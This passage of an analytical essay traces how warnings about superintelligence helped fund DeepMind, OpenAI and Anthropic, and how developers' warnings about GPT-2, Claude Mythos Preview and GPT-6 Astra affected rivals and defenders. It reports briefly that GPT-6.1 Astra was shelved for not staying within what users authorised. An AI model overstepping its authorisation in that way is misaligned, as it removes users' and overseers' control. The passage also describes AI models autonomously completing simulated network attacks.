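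Thiel had funded Yudkowsky's institute, so he already knew the case for AGI. At the meeting, he saw a team that was ready to try building it. He could invest without thinking they would probably succeed. Suppose AGI would be worth $100 billion and his money bought a quarter of the company (both figures are invented). An investor who risks $2.25 million on those terms comes out ahead on average if the chance of success is above one in 11,000. Someone who pays $1 billion for the same share needs a chance above one in 25. A writer who persuades people only that a technology would be hugely valuable can therefore attract a small early investment, but a large investor will want evidence that it works.

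Thiel doesn't seem to have taken the danger as a reason to hold back. Gizmodo reports that he said in a closed-door lecture in September 2025 that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and named Yudkowsky as an example.

About two years after the meeting with Thiel, Hassabis had lunch with Elon Musk at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk explained that he wanted to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow and destroy humanity there too. Musk hadn't thought of that and was speechless. According to Metz and colleagues, he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the creation of the technology. The story presumably comes from the two men themselves and may have become more dramatic in the retelling. Hassabis was looking for money, though he may well have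 meant the warning. If the story is roughly right, his warning helped fund the technology he was warning about.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also bought a share. Yudkowsky's writing had convinced him that AI might wipe out humanity, and he hoped to have some influence on safety as an investor.

Google's co-founder Larry Page became interested after seeing a demonstration of DeepMind's system playing old Atari video games. By the end of 2012, both Google and Facebook were trying to buy the company. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he believed this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. But he decided to sell when he saw what large companies would pay for AI researchers. Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout but rejected their conditions that nobody use the technology for military purposes and that an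 independent board oversee any AGI. Google accepted the conditions and bought DeepMind for $650 million in January 2014, about half a year before Bostrom's book appeared.

### The fear that Google would be first

Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He also committed $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. The World Economic Forum's *How can we ensure AI benefits humanity?* (2015) described OpenAI as an extension of these long-held worries.

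Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator (YC), published his own warning in February 2015. His post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

Three months later, on 25 May, Altman emailed Musk. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", and promised to support all regulation. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. The Tech Emails Files, an online archive, lists Altman's email among the exhibits from Musk's later lawsuit against him.

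By 24 June Altman was proposing to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", starting with seven to ten people. He and Musk had also been planning a letter on regulation, and Altman suggested waiting to release it until the project was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

Altman assumed that AGI was feasible, and he had already written that it was dangerous. It felt urgent to him because Google might build it first. His comparison with the Manhattan Project fits better than he probably intended, since fear of a rival had also driven many of its scientists. Altman's fear was better founded than theirs, because Google was working on AI and owned DeepMind.

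Musk testified in April 2026 that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Fortune, 2026). Page meant someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Musk also said there had to be "some sort of counterpoint" to Google, according to *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026). Metz and colleagues date the insult to Musk's birthday party in July 2015, and by then he had already agreed to Altman's plan in writing. Unless Page had said the same thing earlier, the quarrel can't have been the origin of OpenAI, though it may have strengthened Musk's resolve. He and Page stopped speaking, and a few weeks later he had dinner with Altman and several researchers to discuss the new laboratory.

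OpenAI launched as a non-profit on 11 December 2015, with $1 billion in pledges. The founders had first considered announcing $100 million, but Musk objected that this would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending" and promised to cover whatever the others didn't provide. According to OpenAI's own account, reported by Fortune (2024), Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave just over $90 million, together about a seventh of the announced sum. The announcement therefore made rich people seem to take AGI several times more seriously than their donations showed.

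OpenAI's founders proposed to prevent a dangerous monopoly on AI by sharing the technology. Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes Altman as wanting AI "freely available to everyone" instead of in the hands of one overwhelmingly powerful entity. The launch statement on OpenAI's website (2015) says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced*, which Conn (2015) posted for the Future of Life Institute the same day, reproduces the statement with the more cautious wording "as is possible safely".

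The Slate Star Codex blog essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) objected within a week. It argued that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, because then nobody can gain too much power by owning the only AI. But Bostrom and others feared a "hard takeoff", in which a machine might go from being as smart as a cow to being far smarter than people in a month. In that case, publishing everything would help whoever was least careful.

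Somebody sent Musk the essay, and he forwarded the message to his colleagues on 2 January 2016. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup." After considering the warning, both men concluded that the company should eventually keep secrets, and neither suggested slowing down.

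In a February 2016 email, Musk estimated p, writing that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10 per cent within two to three years, but might not pass 50. Sutskever told him that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas". Three days later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He was worried even though he thought DeepMind was more likely to fail than succeed, because he expected a disaster if it won. In March AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat one of the world's best Go players, which most researchers had thought was another ten years away.

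### Why the danger didn't put the founders off

Biologists expected a mirror bacterium to be just as dangerous whoever made it, but the founders of the AGI companies thought the outcome of building AGI would depend on who built it. According to Metz and colleagues, DeepMind's founders believed their understanding of the risks uniquely positioned them to protect the world.

The funding model can illustrate the effect of this belief. Suppose a superintelligence is worth 1,000 if its makers keep control of it and −1,000 if it escapes their control. A founder who gives their own company a 0.8 chance of keeping control expects a value of 600 from building it. If the same founder gives Google a 0.4 chance, they expect −200 if Google builds it. If one of the two is certain to build it, building it first is worth 800 to the founder.

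Now suppose that a more frightening warning convinces the founder that an uncontrolled superintelligence would have a value of −5,000. Their own attempt now has an expected result of −200, so they should prefer that nobody build it. But they expect −2,600 if Google builds it, so the more frightening warning has tripled the benefit of getting there first, to 2,400.

The argument for founding a company to build AGI first depends on believing that somebody will build it whatever happens, which Altman stated in his first email, and that the founder's company would be safer than its rival. If the founder thought both companies were equally safe, being first would not reduce the danger, however great it was.

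Founders have an obvious motive to rate themselves highly, and they have disagreed about who deserves the higher rating. In late 2017 Musk tried to take control of OpenAI and merge its efforts with Tesla, his car company. When Altman and the others resisted, he left. In December 2018, according to The Tech Emails Files, he told them that their chance of being relevant was zero and that "unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis". Sutskever had earlier written to Musk that the founders shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, but they could not agree on whom to trust instead. Musk later founded another AI company, xAI.

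### Safety-minded donors and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that later supported the mirror-bacteria group, grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* explains that the staff looked into the subject because the stakes seemed high and few philanthropists were paying attention. They first tried to find out why mainstream computer scientists had responded so little to the arguments about these risks. The scientists might have judged the arguments weak or never looked at them.

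In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, which it hoped would improve OpenAI's approach to safety. The grant was probably about a third of what OpenAI raised from donors other than Musk, so Open Philanthropy paid for a good deal of OpenAI's early work in order to influence it.

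By 2021 AI researchers had little left to learn from the warnings about whether AGI could be built. Dario Amodei had led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, a language model released in 2020 that could write passable text on almost any subject. Researchers at several companies thought such systems could be a path to AGI. Amodei objected to the commercial direction OpenAI had taken when it accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. Metz and colleagues report that he and others went to the board to try to push Altman out, failed, and left. About 15 of them founded Anthropic, intending to build AI under much tighter controls.

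Anthropic's first money again came from people who worried about AI. Tallinn led a $124 million round in 2021. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who belonged to the same philanthropic circles and later went to prison for fraud, led a $580 million round in 2022. They could see from GPT-3 that the technology was advancing, but the warnings gave them a reason to prefer Anthropic to its competitors. In 2023 Amazon and Google, which could expect Anthropic to help sell their computing services, agreed to invest $6 billion between them, more than eight times the total of the first two rounds.

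In The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), Musk says that he backed OpenAI to offset Google's dominance, but that this move and Anthropic's later split from OpenAI sped up the race instead. He is not a neutral witness, because he owns a competitor and had lost his case against OpenAI two months earlier for suing too late. According to Gold and colleagues, OpenAI's lawyer had also told the jury that Musk "occasionally yelled at people for not moving fast enough". But his account fits the emails of 2015, in which he and Altman started a second AGI company because they feared the first.

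### Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky

Altman wrote on 3 February 2023 that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else." He added that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot's newsletter article *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted With Panicked AI* (2023) reproduces the post in full.

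The claim about DeepMind is the best supported, because others have described the introduction to Thiel. The claim about OpenAI is harder to confirm. The emails in which Altman and Musk planned the company in 2015 are about Google and don't mention Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky may have influenced them indirectly, since Bostrom's book drew on his work, and Altman knows better than anyone what he himself had been reading. Altman and Yudkowsky had apparently never met, since Yudkowsky wrote two months before the post that he couldn't remember meeting Altman.

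A press article reposted as *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that Altman may have been trolling a critic who had lost nearly all hope for humanity. He paid the critic a cruel sort of compliment by telling him that his life's work had brought about what he most feared. Altman also used compliments deliberately. In a text message from the trial exhibits, he asks Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member close to Musk, whether it would be a "good idea for me to tweet something nice about Elon".

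Altman could still have been sincere. OpenAI argued that same month that AGI would be safest if it arrived soon but developed gradually, and someone who believes this can sincerely thank a person for speeding it up. Altman also wrote that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

Later writers have tended to overstate Yudkowsky's role. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, calls him a guru who Altman thinks deserves a Nobel Prize, omitting Altman's qualifier "might someday". *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, the Washington Free Beacon's review of Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, says Yudkowsky is regarded as the founder of the field of AGI. But the physicist Mark Gubrud was using the term in 1997, according to TIME, and Legg independently came up with it in 2002 and helped popularise it.

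On a podcast in early 2023, Yudkowsky spoke of OpenAI's creation as a defeat, saying that afterward he had cried alone late at night and thought, "Oh, so this is what humanity will elect to do." His grief doesn't refute Altman's claim, since people can grieve over something they helped to cause, but it shows that a sincere warning can still lead people to build what it warns against.

### Would the money have come anyway?

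In the autumn of 2012 Hinton and two graduate students published a paper on a neural network, a program that learns from examples. Theirs recognised flowers, dogs and cars with surprising accuracy, and they had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, which almost any laboratory could buy. The Chinese company Baidu offered the three $12 million to join. Hinton then held an auction between Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind. DeepMind soon dropped out, and Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million, while it was still rising, because he and his students wanted to work for Google.

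The companies bidding for Hinton wanted better products, and they didn't need to believe in superintelligence to want them. Google had already had some success by then, including a system that had learned to identify cats in YouTube videos, though with only 16 per cent accuracy. Demand for researchers kept growing. When OpenAI was hiring in early 2016, one of its first scientists had turned down a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook.

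Later, larger investments also followed results. Microsoft's 2019 deal with OpenAI gave it a way to build AI into its cloud business. Bill Gates, Microsoft's founder, still doubted in 2022 that language models could work, and asked to see one pass an advanced school biology test. Five months later, Altman's team showed him GPT-4, which got 59 of 60 questions right. By October, Microsoft was adding the technology to its online services. As with Page and the Atari games, a demonstration won support that decades of argument about superintelligence had not.

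In an October 2022 email to his board, which Willison reproduces, Altman proposed giving away a model about as capable as GPT-3. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". He was counting on what economists who model research races call the competition effect. Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a different and more impressive product, and Google hurried to release its own chatbot.

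Google also bought DeepMind before Bostrom published his book, so the book could not have caused the sale. But Yudkowsky and others had been making similar arguments since the early 2000s. People who accepted those arguments were funding DeepMind two years before Hinton's paper, when even a small sum was hard to raise.

How much an early backer matters depends on how many others there are. Suppose that only three people might fund an AGI company and that each has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is 49 per cent. If one of the three has never heard of AGI, that chance drops to 36 per cent. With thirty such people, losing one barely changes the chance, which stays above 99 per cent. DeepMind's position was much closer to the first case in 2010 and to the second by 2013.

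Without Thiel, Hassabis might have found another investor or joined a large company. Neural networks would have improved on much the same schedule, since Hinton's work didn't depend on DeepMind. But Google might have taken longer to aim openly at AGI, and Musk and Altman would have had less reason to found a competitor when they did. The early money probably had more effect on who built AGI and how soon they began competing than on whether anyone would try.

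Those who issued the warnings can reply that silence would have been worse, because if companies were going to develop AI for commercial reasons anyway, nobody would have started early on making it safe. Legg has led DeepMind's work on AGI safety since the company's founding, and DeepMind made oversight a condition of its sale. But the safeguards have been weaker than the founders hoped. When DeepMind's ethics board first met, at SpaceX in August 2015, its host, Musk, was already planning a competitor.

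Defenders of the early investments add that AGI companies whose founders at least fear the technology are better than ones that dismiss the danger. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, told TIME that the risks justify halting development. Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's third founder, has said that the goal is to reduce the harms, not to pause the work.

In the same 2023 TIME interview, Legg estimated a 70 per cent chance that by 2028 researchers would know how to make powerful AI behave as intended, and he still gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by then. If the two were independent, there would be a 15 per cent chance of having AGI by 2028 without knowing how to control it.

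## AI developers' warnings about their own models

When Hassabis warned Musk over lunch about superintelligent machines, nobody knew how to build them. In 2019 OpenAI warned about a model it had already trained, and Anthropic later did the same with a model of its own.

An AI developer that warns about its own model knows that the model works, so its warning comes close to demonstrating that the technology can be built. The same was true of Ron Fouchier, who had already built the flu virus he announced in 2011. Unlike Fouchier, the developer sells AI or hopes to, and a frightening product attracts customers, recruits and reporters. That gives readers a reason to discount the warning, but they can often check it by testing the model or building a similar one.

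### The withheld GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that learns to predict the next word of a text). It had learned from 8 million web pages and could continue almost any opening with a page of coherent prose. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI withheld the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but not the training data or training code.

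OpenAI admitted that GPT-2 needed a few tries to produce a good sample and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, but the quality of its writing still surprised specialists. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalls searching in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence in the output of similar systems, and describes being "pretty shocked" by GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns.

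Competitors could learn without the model that enlarging GPT-2 would probably improve it, which was the most important thing to know. OpenAI explained that GPT-2 was a direct enlargement of a system it had already published, with more than ten times the training data and parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), and that it expected more data and computing power to bring further improvement. The GPT-2 paper included graphs in which performance rose with the size of the model. Jack Clark, who worked on the announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 375* (2024) that he and his colleagues already saw in GPT-2 all the successors that somebody could build by making it larger. In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI held back a data hazard (the model) but published an idea hazard (how to build a better one). By August the chip company Nvidia had trained a model of the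 same kind with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2.

Many readers took the warning for publicity, and the announcement did end by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Clark recalls that some saw it as "weird marketing for a trinket" and others as a betrayal of the openness in OpenAI's name. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether the company was right to withhold the model, but objected to hints about dangers without evidence. Clark now largely agrees with that objection. OpenAI had compared synthetic news articles with real ones, but it had run no experiment on impersonation, for example.

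### The students who copied it

OpenAI had acknowledged from the start that other researchers could reproduce its work. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first, and to gain time for a discussion about what AI researchers should publish. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although none had yet released a full-sized version.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had taught himself machine learning in his free time. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) reports that his copy of GPT-2 took about 200 hours and cost him 600 to 800 euros. Google covered most of the real cost by lending him its machines for free. On 6 June he announced that he would release the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

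A week later Leahy changed his mind and decided not to release his copy. An hour's conversation with OpenAI's staff had not persuaded him, but he came to believe that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers should by then be in the habit of respecting one another's concerns. He gave up little by holding the copy back, because it turned out much weaker than the original. In his *Addendum* he conceded that releasing it would not have had the same impact, but he thought it would have undermined his message.

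Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, did release their copy later that year. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to reproduce. But the two students, who had no experience of language modelling, had reproduced many of its results, mostly by adapting code that other researchers had published for a similar model called Grover. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000, but Google had again supplied it. They also argued that large language models were the best tool for detecting text written by other language models, so releasing one would help defenders.

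Their subtitle was "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". According to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, they told reporters they wanted to show that nobody needed an elite laboratory to make such software. Clark suspects there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had released the model, because fewer people would have wanted to "prove us wrong". In the funding model, withholding GPT-2 raised the value of success (V), since a copy now also proved a point.

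The Brown students' own words support Clark, at least for their project. But some of the other groups would surely have built large language models anyway, because they were already working on them. Several also followed OpenAI's example. The Grover team released its model in stages, and the AI company Hugging Face withheld some of its own models.

### What nine months bought

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. It said that by then others had released larger models and it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, so there was little reason to keep withholding the full model.

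During those months the company monitored online forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, which *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) attributes to press coverage of the announcement. The discussion had died down by mid-May. The people involved understood little about machine learning, and the company found no sign that they were writing code. It had therefore observed an attention hazard, but only among people who had almost no ability to misuse the model. It could not observe skilled criminals or intelligence services, though it knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

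Looking back after five years, Clark writes that all the misuses on OpenAI's list happened, but mostly much later and with much better systems, and that they have so far done less harm than he and his colleagues feared. They had asked what an "evil OpenAI" might do, although few organisations had comparable skills. Misuse spread once companies offered chatbots and image generators that anyone could use.

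The delay was also short relative to how quickly copying became cheaper. According to figures from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 seven years later, a fall by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the fall was steady, the cost of a copy roughly halved during the nine months for which OpenAI held back the full model.

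### Claude Mythos Preview

Clark and Dario Amodei had both put their names to the GPT-2 announcement. On 7 April 2026 their new company, Anthropic, announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to put it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) presents it as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company's security team was most worried by the model's ability to turn such flaws into complete attacks.

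Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The aim was for them to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It also published a 244-page document about the model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it had never before published such a document for a model it wasn't selling.

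Outsiders could at first check very little of this, because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired in April and publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that this made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published hashes, short strings of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from its hash, but once the authors release it, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the document is the same one. A matching hash proves that Anthropic had a particular report in April, but not that the flaw was serious.

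The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was the first to finish a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the Institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network.

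Invented numbers can show how much an independent test adds to a developer's warning. Suppose a reader thinks Mythos is equally likely to be a real advance or an ordinary model. The company would warn about a real advance with a probability of 0.9, but if it likes attention, it might also warn about an ordinary model with a probability of 0.5. After the warning, the reader should put the chance of a real advance at 0.64. If an independent laboratory then gets a striking result, which has a probability of 0.8 for a real advance and 0.05 for an ordinary model, the estimate rises to 0.97. Both defenders and rivals can then rely more on the warning.

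### What a rival could learn

Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos's ability to break into computers emerged from general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working independently, not from specific training. This may have been the most useful detail for a competitor, because every leading AI company was already trying to improve those skills and could expect the same result without a special method. They also report that engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a working attack by morning. An attacker could learn from this that the next such model would require little expertise to use.

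Some of Anthropic's competitors could use Mythos themselves rather than rely on the announcement. Google and Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, were among the partners with access. Many of the partners had been using the model for several weeks before 7 April.

In May, about five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the Institute reported that GPT-5.5, a new model from OpenAI, had also finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Even if OpenAI had heard about Mythos from one of the partners in March, it would have had only about two months to respond, and companies usually spend longer than that preparing, training and testing a large model. In that time OpenAI could have changed the release date or the safeguards, and perhaps the final stage of training. But most of GPT-5.5's ability almost certainly came from work that began before anyone outside Anthropic knew about Mythos.

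Competitors could also have seen the trend without Anthropic's help. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's abilities in this field were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, two months before the announcement, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Laboratories that read those estimates had little reason to doubt that a model like Mythos was coming, though they might not have expected it so soon.

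James Conant named the British report of 1941 as a reason the American government took the bomb more seriously. No rival developer or investor seems to have said anything comparable about the Mythos announcement. This is weak evidence that the announcement had no such effect, because a company is unlikely to say publicly that it is following a competitor. A rival could have moved staff or money to cybersecurity after 7 April without telling anyone.

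Anthropic wrote in the announcement that the new capabilities were another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". An American official could read this as a case for spending more. An official in China could conclude that an American company already had the capability and wanted its government to stay ahead. Like Einstein's letter, the announcement combined news that something was feasible with a reason to fear a rival.

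### Was Mythos ahead of the trend?

In May 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, argued that Mythos was close to the existing trend. If he was right, Anthropic had exaggerated, but it had also told its rivals very little that was new. Anthropic could then be guilty of both hype and tipping off competitors only if those rivals believed the exaggeration.

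The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability into one index. The group's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 only two or three months ahead. Part of the earlier disagreement came from confusing two versions of Mythos. Some sceptics had fairly compared GPT-5.5 with the first version, which was about as good, but the partners received a stronger one. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by mid-May the Institute had tested a newer version, which finished the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second simulation, which no earlier model had done.

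These results mostly concern exploiting flaws that have already been found. Marcus's view holds up better on finding them. The security company AISLE claims that some small models that anyone can download recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos's results for curl, a heavily checked piece of software, contained one minor flaw and four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than the tools he already had.

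Epoch AI also counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations, and found the number 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. This seems to support Anthropic's claims, but the partners had also just received free use of the model worth up to $100 million, and might have found many of the flaws by spending the same money on an older model. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos was not just hype, but leaves open how much better it was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

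Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 went on sale without causing a catastrophe. This is evidence against the most alarming predictions but not against the tests, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool and defenders were fixing thousands of flaws in the same months.

### Advertising and defence

It is easier to accuse Anthropic of advertising in 2026 than OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI had hardly anything to sell. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it named famous companies as users, gave the price they would pay once their credits ran out, and claimed the highest scores of any model on several coding tests. On 9 June, two months after holding Mythos Preview back, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking. A customer could reasonably see the first announcement as an advertisement for Mythos 5.

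Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its best model, paid for other companies to use it, and submitted it to a government laboratory that might have found it ordinary. A firm that wanted only publicity could have got it for less. The sacrifice may have been smaller than it looks if Anthropic was short of computing capacity, since restricting sales would then have lost it less revenue. A rival that reads the laboratory's results learns that the model works, whether Anthropic published its warning out of conscience or for money.

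Defenders used what they learned. Palo Alto Networks, a security company and one of the partners, reported that Mythos and other recent models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. The Institute expected other developers to build similar models and urged ordinary organisations to install updates, control access and keep proper logs. Unlike with GPT-2, there is good evidence that people acted on the warning, and most of them did so for defence.

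Anthropic could have told its partners about the flaws in private. The best defence of the public announcement is that a fix protects only those who install it, and nobody can privately warn everyone who runs a computer.

A public warning can help defenders more than a private one even if it leads attackers to get a comparable model sooner. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers would get such a model six months after a private warning, and that defenders would repair 800 flaws a month until then, or 4,800 in all. After a public warning, defenders would repair 1,000 a month, but rivals may hurry and attackers may get the model sooner. Defenders would still repair more flaws in total as long as the attackers' model arrived less than about five weeks early. The real figures would be hard to measure, but the example shows why it matters so much whether rivals learned anything from the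 warning. If GPT-5.5 was already in development, the announcement probably did little to hurry OpenAI.

Anthropic could also have published less. Administrators needed to know that attacks would soon become easier and that they should install updates faster, but not that the model's abilities had emerged without special training. That detail mainly interests people who build models, although it also helps governments see that the next general-purpose model from any company may have the same abilities.

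### OpenAI's warnings about GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company named Astra its first model at that level on 1 September. Two days later, OpenAI began offering Astra to selected organisations. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

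Other developers could learn much less about feasibility from this than from the Mythos announcement, because they had already known for four months that a model could carry out a long attack by itself, and Anthropic had since released a stronger model. Defenders had less than four weeks between the first warning and the first release. The August announcement was still unusual because OpenAI warned about a level when it was not yet sure the model had reached it, rather than waiting until it could make a more impressive claim.

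At the end of September OpenAI shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what its users authorised. A competitor has little reason to copy that failure. An attacker can use a model that breaks into other people's computers, but a model that ignores its instructions is a nuisance to anyone who runs it, even an attacker. In the funding model, most news about hacking ability raises V, but news of disobedience lowers it, as the warning about mirror bacteria did.

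### How long a secret would have lasted

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best private ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that gap is counted from 7 April, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would appear between early August and early November. Because Mythos was ahead of the trend, open-weight models may take longer than usual to match it.

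The estimate comes from a period in which companies announced and sold their best models almost as soon as they had finished them, so developers of open-weight models could read the announcements and study the products. The estimate therefore can't show how far behind those developers would be if the leading companies kept their models secret. It better indicates how long a company can expect to stay ahead after issuing a warning.

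Anthropic promised to reveal the details behind each hash no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August. By then, attackers might already have had a downloadable model that could find the flaw without help.

On 6 October 2026, six months after the announcement, Anthropic widened access again. Security professionals can now apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer of the filters that block requests about hacking. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by making increasingly large versions public, whereas Anthropic chooses who may use a model's full abilities. It can refuse applicants or withdraw permission later, but this control lasts only while applicants can't download an equally capable model from another source.

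## Warnings about superintelligence and government AI programmes

In 1940 physicists warned governments about a weapon that only a state could afford to build. By 2024 private companies were spending billions on AI, so a government that believed a warning about superintelligence had more options. It could fund its own programme, regulate the companies, negotiate with rival states or leave the companies alone.

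### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the American government to build superintelligence. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page series of essays, he wrote that companies' plans had grown within a year from $10 billion computing clusters to trillion-dollar ones. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

Aschenbrenner extrapolated from recent progress. He judged that GPT-2 had roughly the abilities of a preschool child and that GPT-4, four years later, had those of a bright high-school pupil. He estimated that the computing power behind the leading models grew about threefold a year and that better algorithms contributed another factor of three. Together these amount to a roughly tenfold increase every year, which he expected to produce a second jump of the same size by 2027. The comparison with children is the weak point of the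 argument, because a model that does as well as a bright pupil in an exam may still be unable to do a job.

Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would follow AGI and a government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes him as calling superintelligence the country's "most important national defense project". He also warned that, unless American laboratories improved their security, they would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. A reader in Beijing could learn from this warning that the laboratories had secrets worth stealing and guarded them badly. That information lowers a rival's expected cost (C) in the funding model.

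Aschenbrenner also complained that "virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI". This argument was aimed at investors, who responded before any government did. Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross provided the first money for a hedge fund he named after the essays. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) puts their contribution at roughly $225 million. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, reports that the fund was worth $1.5 billion by October 2025.

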